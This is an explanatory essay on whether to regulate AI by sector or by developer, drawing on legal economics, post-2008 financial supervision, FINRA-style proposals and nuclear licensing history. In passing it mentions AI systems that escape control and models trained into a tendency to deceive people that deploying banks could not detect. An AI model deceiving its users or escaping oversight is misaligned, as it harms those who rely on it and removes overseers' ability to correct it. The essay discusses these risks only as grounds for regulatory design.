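# What the regulation of earlier technologies shows about regulating AI by sector or by developer

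## What regulating by sector and by developer mean

AI regulation is the set of legal duties that governments place on the people and organisations that build, supply or use artificial intelligence. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as varied as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and AI systems that escape control. Most of these bills involve a choice about whether to put the duty on the company that makes an AI system or on the hospital, bank, employer or private person who uses it. Supporters of each approach cite how governments handled earlier technologies.

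### One model, from the chip to the user

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sells access to it. A hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes, a bank to help decide loan applications, and a family to answer any questions they have. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the path to such uses into seven stages, and a rule could apply at any of them.

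Governments can regulate AI before the company has trained anything, because training requires specialised chips. The supply of these chips depends on a few firms. TSMC fabricates about 90% of advanced chips, and ASML supplies all of the extreme ultraviolet machines that the leading factories use. A government that restricts chip exports can therefore hinder developers outside its courts' jurisdiction. Such a restriction also affects harmless uses, since a chip that trains a medical model could equally train a model for designing weapons. If the company rents its chips from a cloud provider, the law could require the provider to check who its largest customers are. The law can also regulate suppliers of training data, and privacy law already binds some of them. Illinois, for instance, requires consent for the collection of biometric data.

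Training produces the model, a large set of numerical parameters ("weights") that turn an input into text, images or predictions. At this stage a rule could require the company to test for dangerous capabilities, guard the weights against theft, or publish a safety plan. It could also forbid release until an official has approved the model, a form of licensing. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that the certifier would have to foresee every tool and setting the system might meet, including tools not yet invented. It recommends continuous evaluation after release, patterned on the rules for driving and practising medicine.

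The hospital usually receives a system, meaning one or more models together with an interface, data connections and guardrails. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the model from the system and treats it as a component, a distinction that LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes as somewhat artificial. Before the system reaches the hospital, another firm may fine-tune the developer's model, that is, train it further for medical work. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can then cleanly separate the product into the parts that each firm contributed, which makes blame hard to apportion. The EU addresses this by giving a deployer who substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, the legal duties of a provider.

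A system used in a hospital or a bank is subject to laws much older than itself. Diallo (2023), in *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, gives an example for each. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act governs how healthcare tools handle patients' data, whether or not the tools contain AI. The American consumer finance regulator told lenders in 2023 that, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, those who use AI must avoid discrimination and explain in detail why they turned an applicant down. A further rule might require a loan officer to sign off on each important decision, though critics expect many officers would approve the AI's answer without checking it.

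The home has no comparable regulator. Criminal law and the law of civil wrongs apply to families as they do to anyone, but beyond that a government has to work through the company that supplies the chatbot. It can require parental consent or break reminders, or make the company pay for harm. One mother has sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, and another family has sued OpenAI over the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son. Other businesses can also intervene after a chatbot has answered. If it tells someone how to make a poison, the online shop that sells the ingredients can check who is buying them.

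### Makers, users and triggers

A developer-level rule places duties on whoever builds a technology or supplies it to others, however it is later used. A use-level rule covers a particular application and places duties on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the AI system in its own work or product, such as a hospital or a bank. Use-level rules usually take the form of sector regulation, in which each industry's existing regulator governs the technology within that industry. The operator is whoever runs a technology day to day. A utility may operate a reactor that another firm designed, while an AI company that runs its own public chatbot is its developer, deployer and operator.

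Each rule also needs a trigger, the fact that makes it apply to someone. For the bank, this might be deciding on a loan. The trigger for a developer-level rule is a feature of either the model or the company. Model-based rules most often use the amount of computation in the model's training. California's bill SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and a later version added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Entity-based rules use the company's size or spending. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour this kind of rule for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) and offer $1 billion a year of AI research spending as an illustrative trigger.

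Any fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two American research centres held in 2023, compare computation thresholds with the rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000. That rule led many customers to split large payments into small ones. Workshop participants also considered benchmark scores, development cost and the number of users as triggers, and Toner and Fist judge none of them perfect. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI gave technical advice, and Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.

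A rule's label can also mislead, because whether the rule regulates uses or developers depends on who has to change what they do. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of American state AI bills from Truth on the Market, finds that roughly three-quarters of the bills concern uses. But it adds that a fraud law that makes model developers liable for their customers' frauds looks like a use-level rule and in practice forces developers to redesign their models.

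Most legal systems mix the two kinds of regulation because no single actor can see or prevent everything. A bank can examine its own lending for bias, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not even know that the bank is using it. But if training gives the model a tendency to deceive people, as Ball and Ramakrishnan fear, the bank will have little way to detect it. Harms also vary in how much they depend on context. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whoever asks for it, while a fabricated speech may be satire in one place and election fraud in another.

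One legal principle holds liable the party who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein apply it to false medical advice from an AI system and get no clear answer. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the advice. Under product liability law, the victim doesn't have to settle this question, because everyone in the chain of sale is liable and the court decides who finally pays.

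### Two claims about history

The best-known historical argument for use-level rules is in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), which holds that governments have long regulated technology "based on how it's used, not how it's made." Perault's first example is computers. He knows of no single statute on how companies build them, but a person who commits a crime with a computer is still responsible for the crime. In the 1990s, Congress helped the internet grow without placing burdens on TCP/IP, the protocol that connects computer networks, or on HTTP and SMTP, the protocols for websites and email. His last example is the hammer. The law punishes whoever hurts someone with a hammer and has no separate regime for how to make one.

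Perault wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups. His post argues that duties on developers would hurt small AI companies and help large ones. The firm's interest in startups may explain why none of his examples is a drug, a reactor or an aircraft, though it is no reason to think he is wrong.

The reasoning behind this history appeared before his post, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which argues that nobody can make a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, incapable of causing harm. A government that insisted on harmless models would therefore have to stop people from using the models directly and leave them only a narrow service that the developer controls.

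One argument against Perault is that governments have controlled dangerous technologies at their source. Wang and colleagues describe nuclear safety as resting on strict control of access to nuclear materials and on specific rules for the facilities that handle them, because a meltdown or lasting contamination is too severe to deal with afterwards. Efforts to prevent biological weapons have also relied on controlling hazardous materials and laboratories. But Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators generally start from uses and consequences, and keep rules about the technology itself for severe and plausible risks that other rules cannot practically address. One of the four co-authors works at Microsoft Research, whose parent company sells AI.

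People who look to dangerous technologies for guidance on regulating AI disagree about which one to copy. In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, Javorsky criticizes what she regards as an arms race among the leading AI companies. She thinks the American approach to bioweapons and biotechnology is a better model for AI than nuclear policy.

Perault's sentence is false as a statement about all technology. Drug regulators approve individual medicines before sale, and from 1946 the US Atomic Energy Commission supervised every use of atomic energy, military or civilian. The Commission is the contrasting case in an essay in The Spectator Australia that supports Perault's view of electricity. According to the essay, electricity did well because governments regulated it industry by industry, and it would have done worse under a single department.

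The weaker claim that governments have mostly regulated users and left makers alone could still be true. But it would support Perault's advice only if this practice worked better than rules on makers would have, and if AI resembles the technologies for which it worked. The source-control argument depends on the same two conditions. Governments' restrictions on plutonium show what they feared, but not how much harm the restrictions prevented or whether AI has a comparable component.

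### What "more effective" could mean

Advocates often call one kind of rule more effective without saying at what. Four measures keep the possible meanings apart.

The most obvious way to judge a rule is by the deaths, injuries and losses it prevents. Making companies pay compensation afterwards can make them careful, but it comes too late for the victims of a cyberattack or for an election that a deepfake has already swayed. Enforcement also matters, and Curl and Rozenshtein stress that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the size of the penalty.

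A rule can prevent much of one harm and leave others untouched, so the range of risks it covers needs a separate measure. Fair-lending law covers biased loan decisions but not a spy's theft of a developer's secrets. Frontier rules can cover that theft but not biased lending. Toner and Fist, who think frontier rules are worthwhile, say that discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly do not come from the most advanced systems.

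Regulation also hinders useful activity by adding paperwork and delay and by leading people to give up good uses. Illinois has banned AI therapy chatbots, which protects patients from any harm the chatbots would have done but also denies them any help. A lender that stops using an algorithm for fear of bias returns the decision to people, who have their own biases. Large firms can usually afford testing more easily than small ones, so the cost may also reduce competition.

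Ease of correction is the measure the debate most often neglects. Lawmakers will get some rules wrong, and it matters how soon they can notice and fix them. The Center for Data Innovation observes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds by its own delegated act, while California's current frontier law requires only an annual reassessment. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* warns that the effects of rules on model development may be impossible to undo. The same worry applies to a rule that comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

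### What kinds of evidence exist

Governments tend to control makers strictly when a technology already frightens people. Simply comparing nuclear reactors with toasters would therefore confuse the effect of the rules with the danger of the technology. Researchers have approached this problem in several ways, each with its own limitations.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
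|---|---|---|
| Theory | The conditions under which rules on makers or on users should work better | Whether a real industry meets those conditions |
| Long records of one industry | How costs and safety changed over decades under a set of rules | How much of the change the rules caused |
| Accident statistics | Whether deaths or injuries fell after a rule took effect | Much about disasters too rare to have a rate |
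| Comparison of countries | How the same science fared under different laws | The effect of law apart from politics, markets and public opinion |
| Changes in law | What happened when a legislature altered one rule in a known year | Whether the same change would work elsewhere |
| Case reports | How a control held or failed, step by step | How often it holds or fails |
| Observation of AI laws | Whom the laws cover and what companies do in response | Long-run effects, since the laws are young |
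| Reviews | Where scholars agree, and which comparisons they reject | More than the underlying studies support |

Apart from observation of AI laws, these kinds of evidence come largely from other technologies, and applying them to AI requires judging how similar those technologies are to it. Wang and colleagues note that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone, in part because the makers could not foresee them. A model developer can argue much the same about the bank's loan decisions. But a developer that hosts its own model can watch how customers use it, and can alter or withdraw it, which a telephone maker could not do once the telephone had left the factory. If the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, it loses most of that control, and the telephone becomes a better comparison.

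## What theory predicts, and what finance adds

The principle that Curl and Rozenshtein applied to false medical advice comes from legal economists, who devised it for ordinary accidents. Legal economists have also worked out when governments should set safety rules in advance and when they can rely on lawsuits. Financial regulators have had a related argument over whether to supervise large firms or risky activities, which has already involved a statute, a court case and two policy reversals.

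### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party will pay for a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents, and will otherwise compensate the victim.

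Suppose a language model sometimes includes made-up drug doses in its summaries of patients' notes. The developer might fix the fault for every hospital by retraining the model once, while each hospital would have to pay staff to check every summary against the original, so the developer is the cheaper avoider. Now suppose the summaries are accurate, but patients come to harm because doctors at one hospital read them instead of the allergy record. The hospital can change its procedure at almost no cost, while the developer could help only by learning how each of its customers works.

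Often nobody knows in advance who could prevent a harm more cheaply. When that happens, Calabresi advised putting the loss on whoever could most easily bargain to shift it. A developer and a hospital already have a contract, so if the law holds the hospital liable for harm that the developer could prevent more cheaply, the hospital can demand a warranty or a lower price. Holding the wrong party liable therefore matters less when the two can bargain. A family that signs up for a chatbot has no such bargaining power, and the victim of a cyberattack has no contract with the developer.

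### Rules in advance or damages afterwards

Calabresi's test identifies who should bear a loss, but a government could make that party careful by prescribing precautions or by making it pay damages. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two methods in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that the better choice depends on who knows the risk, whether the party at fault can pay, whether it can escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer.

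Firms usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, which favours liability over regulation. A firm that expects to pay for its accidents will use what it knows to prevent them, whereas a regulator who knows less will demand too much of some firms and too little of others. An AI developer sees its training data and test results before any official does. Its advantage is smaller than a toaster maker's, though, because researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A bank knows its borrowers and staff far better than it knows the model it rents. But bank examiners also know a good deal about lending, so the bank's advantage over them is fairly small there.

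The ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Take a developer worth $1 billion whose model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even if $50 million would remove the danger. A rule that requires prevention in advance can make it spend the money. Most deployers cause smaller harms. A hospital that misreads one patient's notes, for example, can usually pay for the harm, often through its insurer.

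Liability also fails when victims do not sue. They may not know who harmed them, the harm may appear years later, or each victim may lose too little to justify going to court. Someone refused a loan knows which bank refused it, but may never learn that an algorithm played a part. Developers are harder to sue, because one firm may fine-tune a developer's model before a hospital configures it, and a criminal who uses the model will try to hide the fact. The families who sued chatbot companies over suicides could do so more directly because those companies ran the chatbots themselves.

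Liability generally costs less to administer than regulation, because courts mostly spend money after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to inspect careful and careless firms alike. This advantage is smaller when there are few firms to inspect. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI development. Deployers number in the thousands at least, but many banks and hospitals already have inspectors, who could check the use of AI during their existing visits.

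Shavell's conditions therefore make the case for advance rules strongest for developers whose models could cause a disaster, because they could not pay for the damage and the government would have few of them to supervise. For hospitals and banks, governments can rely more on liability and existing supervision. Shavell expected many activities to need both methods, and he warned that compliance with a rule should not automatically excuse a firm from liability, since the regulator will have missed things that the firm knows. However, he compared two ways of controlling the same party and did not ask which party in a supply chain to control, and a government can sue or license either a developer or a deployer.

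### A worked example

Whether to regulate the developer or the deployers depends on where harm arises and how many deployers there are. Suppose, for illustration, that flaws built into a model, such as a tendency to write insecure software, cost society $200 million a year, and that harm from how the model is used, such as a lender's misuse of a sound model, costs another $200 million.

A developer rule costs $50 million a year and removes 70% of the built-in harm but only 10% of the context harm. A use rule costs each of 1,000 deployers $100,000. It removes 70% of the context harm and 5% of the built-in harm, since deployers occasionally catch a fault in the model.

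| Rule | Built-in harm removed | Context harm removed | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer rule alone | $140M | $20M | $50M | $110M |
| Use rule alone | $10M | $140M | $100M | $50M |
| Both | $143M | $146M | $150M | $139M |

The last row assumes that each rule removes its usual share of the harm the other leaves. The developer rule leaves $60 million of built-in harm, and the use rule removes 5% of that, or $3 million. Together the rules remove $289 million. This is less than the sum of what each would remove alone, $310 million, because their effects partly overlap.

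The developer rule has the larger net gain in a direct comparison largely because it costs little to apply to a few firms. If the total harm stays the same, the use rule's net gain is $150 million minus $0.1 million for each deployer, which exceeds the developer rule's $110 million when there are fewer than 400 deployers. A model that only a few hundred hospitals use might meet this condition, unlike a general-purpose model with customers in every industry.

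Combining the developer rule and the use rule works better than either alone until the number of deployers reaches 1,290. Beyond that, adding the use rule to the developer rule costs more than the $129 million of further harm it prevents. A government could then limit the use rule to the deployers who do the most damage, which is roughly what sector regulation of banks and hospitals does.

The origin of the harm matters as much as the number of deployers. If total harm stays at $400 million and the number of deployers at 1,000, the use rule does better than the developer rule when built-in harm is below about $152 million, or 38% of the total. People who expect AI to do damage mainly through biased loans and careless doctors will estimate a low built-in share, while those who fear deceptive models will estimate a high one. Nobody has good measurements of this share or of how much harm either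 kind of rule would remove.

### The case for regulating the company

A government that wants to regulate developers still has to decide which ones to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based rules because they find fault with the alternatives, beginning with thresholds of training computation. They accept that the law often uses rough proxies for danger, but argue that this one stopped tracking capability soon after legislators adopted it. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 improved through training that taught it to reason before answering, without a vastly larger training run. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below California's proposed threshold of 10^26 operations. Such models also do better when they have longer to think, and a training threshold does not count that extra computation.

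Even counting the operations is difficult. If a company trained its model on text that another model generated, the law would have to specify whether the computation used to generate that text counts. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so it would have to specify whether to count the lost work too. The same goes for any learning a future model might do while customers use it. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently and so cover different models.

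Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, finds the same weakness in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities, but Caputo expects it to rely mostly on the threshold because officials cannot evaluate every model. When he wrote, several leading companies had reportedly found larger training runs disappointing. Others disputed that diagnosis, but his criticism requires only that other methods also add capability. Legislators still use the measure. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

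A law could instead name the dangerous capability, such as a persistent tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts disagree about how to measure such tendencies, and that such a law would give companies a reason not to look for them. This is a serious drawback, because the public depends largely on developers for information about what their models can do.

They also describe risks that no user could address. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might use a powerful model internally for months, or combine a capable model that contains little information about pathogens with a weaker one that contains a lot. In these cases harm could occur before any customer used the developer's products, and some of it would not come from any particular model. A rule on how AI is used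 could cover some of this activity, such as a developer's trading on financial markets, but not all of it.

Their main evidence against use rules is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and users other than small businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to services or employment. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it might have covered many small steps leading to the final one. An employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, since the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or to draft the job description with a language model.

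The example shows that a use rule can be very expensive when it covers the whole economy, but it is weaker evidence against narrow use rules. Fair-lending law, for instance, applies to an identifiable decision by an identifiable lender. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves think impact assessments could be reasonable for banks and insurers that use AI to decide on loans or claims.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company instead, if it spent $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than the design of its models, and a high threshold spares startups. The law would not have to define a "new" model, because it could require covered companies to report at fixed intervals on any dangerous capability found in anything they are training, storing or selling.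 The duties could be as light as disclosure or as heavy as those on nuclear plants. Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse no particular set, so their argument concerns whom to regulate and leaves open how much the regulation would improve safety. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

### Three tests of the company trigger

An obvious way to avoid the trigger is to divide the research among several subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Courts and regulators have long dealt with similar schemes; banking law, for instance, looks at who controls a group of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be easy to spot in an industry with so few leading firms. Their wording may cause more trouble, because it counts research that aims at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company with a search engine and a chip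 business could argue for years about which of its engineers were doing such research.

Dangerous models from smaller companies are a harder problem. Ball estimates that the cost of any AI capability falls to about a tenth within roughly a year. On that estimate, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop now would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after, well below the trigger. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Caputo expects more companies to reach the frontier if scale becomes less important, which would weaken the assumption that regulators need to watch only a handful of firms.

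Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest strengthening power grids and other infrastructure against attack, and note that strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty. An entity-based rule might then serve mostly as an early warning, giving governments a year or so to prepare for a capability before many others have it. That could still justify the rule, but it is a smaller benefit than preventing the harm.

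Supporters of use rules can also argue that these rules respond to actual harm. When a lender discriminates or a swindler clones a voice, there is a victim, and a regulator can count the victims and change the rule if their number does not fall. A rule on developers addresses what researchers fear models may do, so it is hard to tell whether it has worked. This makes use rules easier to correct, though HB 1709 shows that this is not always so, since a job advertisement on social media has no obvious victim. Responding to harm is also a poor method when the first serious case could be a disaster. If smaller accidents would give warning, a government can wait and regulate the uses that prove harmful. If not, it needs information from developers beforehand, which is what Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want their rules to supply.

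### How finance tried to regulate the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan take finance as their main precedent. They argue that a lapse inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drugmaker's actions after a drug leaves the factory do not usually make that drug more dangerous. An AI service is like the financial product in this respect, because its developer keeps changing and monitoring it. They say little about what happened when American regulators tried to extend company-level supervision beyond banks.

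The attempt followed the 2008 financial crisis, when the government rescued AIG, an insurance group. One of AIG's units had guaranteed vast amounts of mortgage-related debt. State regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies and a federal agency nominally supervised the group, but they had not stopped the unit from endangering the whole group. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The council could designate a non-bank firm whose distress or activities might threaten the financial system, and the Federal Reserve would then supervise that firm under stricter standards.

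The council first looked for firms with at least $50 billion in assets that also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as one for total debt, and then judged each firm individually. In 2013 it designated the insurers AIG and Prudential, along with GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. It added MetLife, another insurer, in December 2014.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal district court rescinded the designation. Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the council had not followed its own guidance, because it assumed that MetLife was in distress without assessing how vulnerable the company was to distress. She also found that the council should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018.

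GE Capital instead sold much of its business, more than halving its assets, and the council released it from the list in June 2016. Supporters of entity-based rules can count this as a success, since a firm that had worried regulators became smaller and safer. But General Electric also had commercial reasons for leaving finance, and some of the assets it sold still carried risk under new owners. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, which emptied the list.

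In December 2019 the council changed its approach, though the statute stayed the same. It would first look for risky activities across the market and ask existing regulators to deal with them, and it would consider designating a firm only if that failed. Before designating a firm, it would have to weigh costs against benefits and estimate how likely the firm was to get into trouble. In November 2023, under a new administration, the council removed these requirements and again treated designation as an ordinary option. Janet Yellen, then the Treasury secretary, had argued that the 2019 guidance created inappropriate hurdles to designation. The council designated no non-bank firm under the 2023 guidance before the administration changed in January 2025, and the list of designated firms was still empty at the end of that year, though the council still has the statutory power to designate them.

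This history cannot show whether designation makes the financial system safer, because only four firms were designated, most of them for a few years, and no comparable crisis tested them. It does suggest that a power is less durable when it depends on officials' judgement of each firm, since the firm can contest that judgement in court and the next administration can reinterpret it. A fixed spending trigger like the $1 billion one would leave less to dispute, but regulators would have no way to reach a small company that was plainly dangerous.

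Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, have tried to work out when each approach is appropriate. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), Borio, Claessens and Tarashev define activity-based rules as constraints on an activity by itself, and entity-based rules as constraints on the combination of activities within a firm. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and makes loans that borrowers repay over years. The danger comes from doing both, so regulators need a requirement on the whole bank, such as a minimum amount of capital. Activity-based rules better suit a market in which many firms do the same risky thing and the failure of any one would matter little. The economists see a case for relying more on entity-based rules for large technology companies that have moved into finance.

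Applied to AI, their distinction supports regulating uses by sector and frontier developers as whole firms. A regulator can constrain loan decisions in isolation, whichever bank makes them and whatever software it uses. A frontier developer trains models, guards their weights, uses them in its own research and serves them to millions of customers, and a fault in one of these activities can spread to the others. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a single successful attack on a widely used model could disrupt systems across the economy, much as one bank's failure spreads to its creditors.

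The comparison is weaker for remedies. A regulator can require a bank to hold more capital and know roughly what losses that capital will absorb. AI has no agreed equivalent. By Shavell's reasoning, requiring a developer to hold more money would make it more careful, but the money would not stop a model from helping with a cyberattack.

### A FINRA for AI

If AI lacks an agreed safety standard, somebody has to write one and keep it up to date. In 2026 several people proposed borrowing another institution from finance to do this, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry funds FINRA and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Thomas, who had suggested an AI version that April, notes in *Designing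 a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that Congress has used the same arrangement for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Under this arrangement, membership is compulsory, and the body's rules have the force of law once the supervising agency approves them. Members can appeal to that agency and then to the courts.

The idea gained support after a confused summer. In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI significantly changed one of its own at the government's request. Claims Journal reported that both companies objected. Its anonymous sources also described a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

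Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known version in July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that would define a frontier model by its scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger required one. Hassabis hoped to have it working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

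A benchmark trigger measures capability more directly than computation does, but a company might avoid discovering, or might hide, what its model can do. Hassabis thinks that the status of "Frontier Lab" would carry prestige. Prestige may encourage disclosure in mathematics, where companies like to advertise high scores, but less so in tests of whether a model can help to make a weapon. Thomas would start with a threshold of 10^26 training operations and later replace it with a test of capability. He would give the supervising agency control of the threshold, because established companies would otherwise set it to suit themselves. He would also let officials designate individual companies that had plainly structured themselves to evade it. After MetLife, a court would probably want careful reasons for each designation.

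Shavell's condition about knowledge shows most clearly why such a body is attractive. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and a body they fund can hire people the civil service cannot afford, whose pay Thomas estimates at around $1 million a year. The danger is that the companies will write rules that suit themselves. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. He would raise the money through a charge on computing providers, so that no developer could threaten to withhold it. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could impose its own.

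Ball had earlier suggested a looser arrangement, in which the government licenses several private certifiers and developers choose whether to join one. Developers that joined would be protected from liability for their customers' misuse of their models. Competition among certifiers might produce better standards than a single body would. But the protection would remove some of the pressure that Shavell wanted to keep, because a certified developer would have less reason to act on a danger its certifier had missed. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's framework, modeled on the oversight of national banks, goes much further than any of these plans. It would require an AI company worth $1 billion or more to obtain a charter from Congress, and smaller ones to obtain one from a new federal authority. The framework does not define "AI company" (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal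 Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

Critics of the FINRA plan doubt that the institution can work without the rest of financial law. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that FINRA functions only because nearly a century of federal securities law supports it and the SEC oversees and approves its work. FINRA enforces statutes that Congress passed as well as standards that brokers wrote. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but thinks that they cannot replace public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart also report that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight.

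Thomas agrees with much of this. He considers legislation essential, partly because under American constitutional doctrine a private body's rules cannot bind anyone without government approval. He also concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same money, speed and expertise, though he doubts it would. The objection is therefore strongest against the voluntary stage Hassabis would begin with, and against any plan that stops there.

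American policy went no further than voluntary measures in the months that followed. In September the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). By October Bessent was urging the industry to police itself, while a White House task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's responsibility for them, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report on technology’s risks*. A developer that abandoned the September accord would keep its legal right to train and sell models, whereas a firm that FINRA expels can lose its business, because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA.

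## Nuclear power: decades of cost and accident records

For seventy years, nobody in the United States has been allowed to build or run a commercial nuclear reactor without a federal licence. Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to get the same kind of permission. Utilities and regulators have recorded what reactors cost and how often they failed, so researchers can look for the effects of strict licensing in those records as well as predict them.

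### From state monopoly to private licences

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept nuclear technology in the government's hands and created the Atomic Energy Commission to manage it. The law was concerned mainly with weapons and secrecy, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history (Walker and Wellock, 2010). In 1954 Congress passed a new act that let companies own reactors under licence, less because the country needed the electricity than because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian reactors. The new act also made the Commission responsible for continuing the weapons programme, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

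Licensing had two steps. A utility first submitted a safety analysis of its proposed plant and, if the Commission accepted it, received a construction permit. When the finished plant met the safety requirements, the utility received a licence to load fuel and start operating. Engineers knew too little to write universal standards, so the Commission judged each application separately and sometimes let construction begin while safety questions were still open.

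In 1956 a consortium led by Detroit Edison sought permission from the Atomic Energy Commission to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's outside Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Before the Commission had decided, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The Commission then granted a conditional permit by three votes to one and refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor, by then called Fermi 1, and some of its fuel melted, though almost no radioactivity escaped.

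In 1957 Congress responded to the dispute: it wrote the advisory committee into law, made its reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. Congressional staff also considered separating the promotion of nuclear power from the regulation of its safety, but decided against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have struggled to recruit qualified people.

### Why the Commission lost trust

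The conflict between the Commission's jobs became harder to hide as utilities ordered more reactors. Around 1970, small-scale tests cast doubt on the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor's core after a pipe broke. According to Walker and Wellock, the Commission tried to keep the results from the public and from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim requirements, hoping to settle the matter without slowing the licensing of new plants. News of the tests got out anyway, and some scientists at the Commission's own laboratories shared the critics' doubts.

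Other disputes followed the same pattern. The Commission declined to regulate the hot water that plants discharged into rivers and lakes, saying its statute covered only radiation. The courts agreed, but environmentalists came to see the Commission as an opponent. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had interpreted its duties under a new environmental law far too narrowly.

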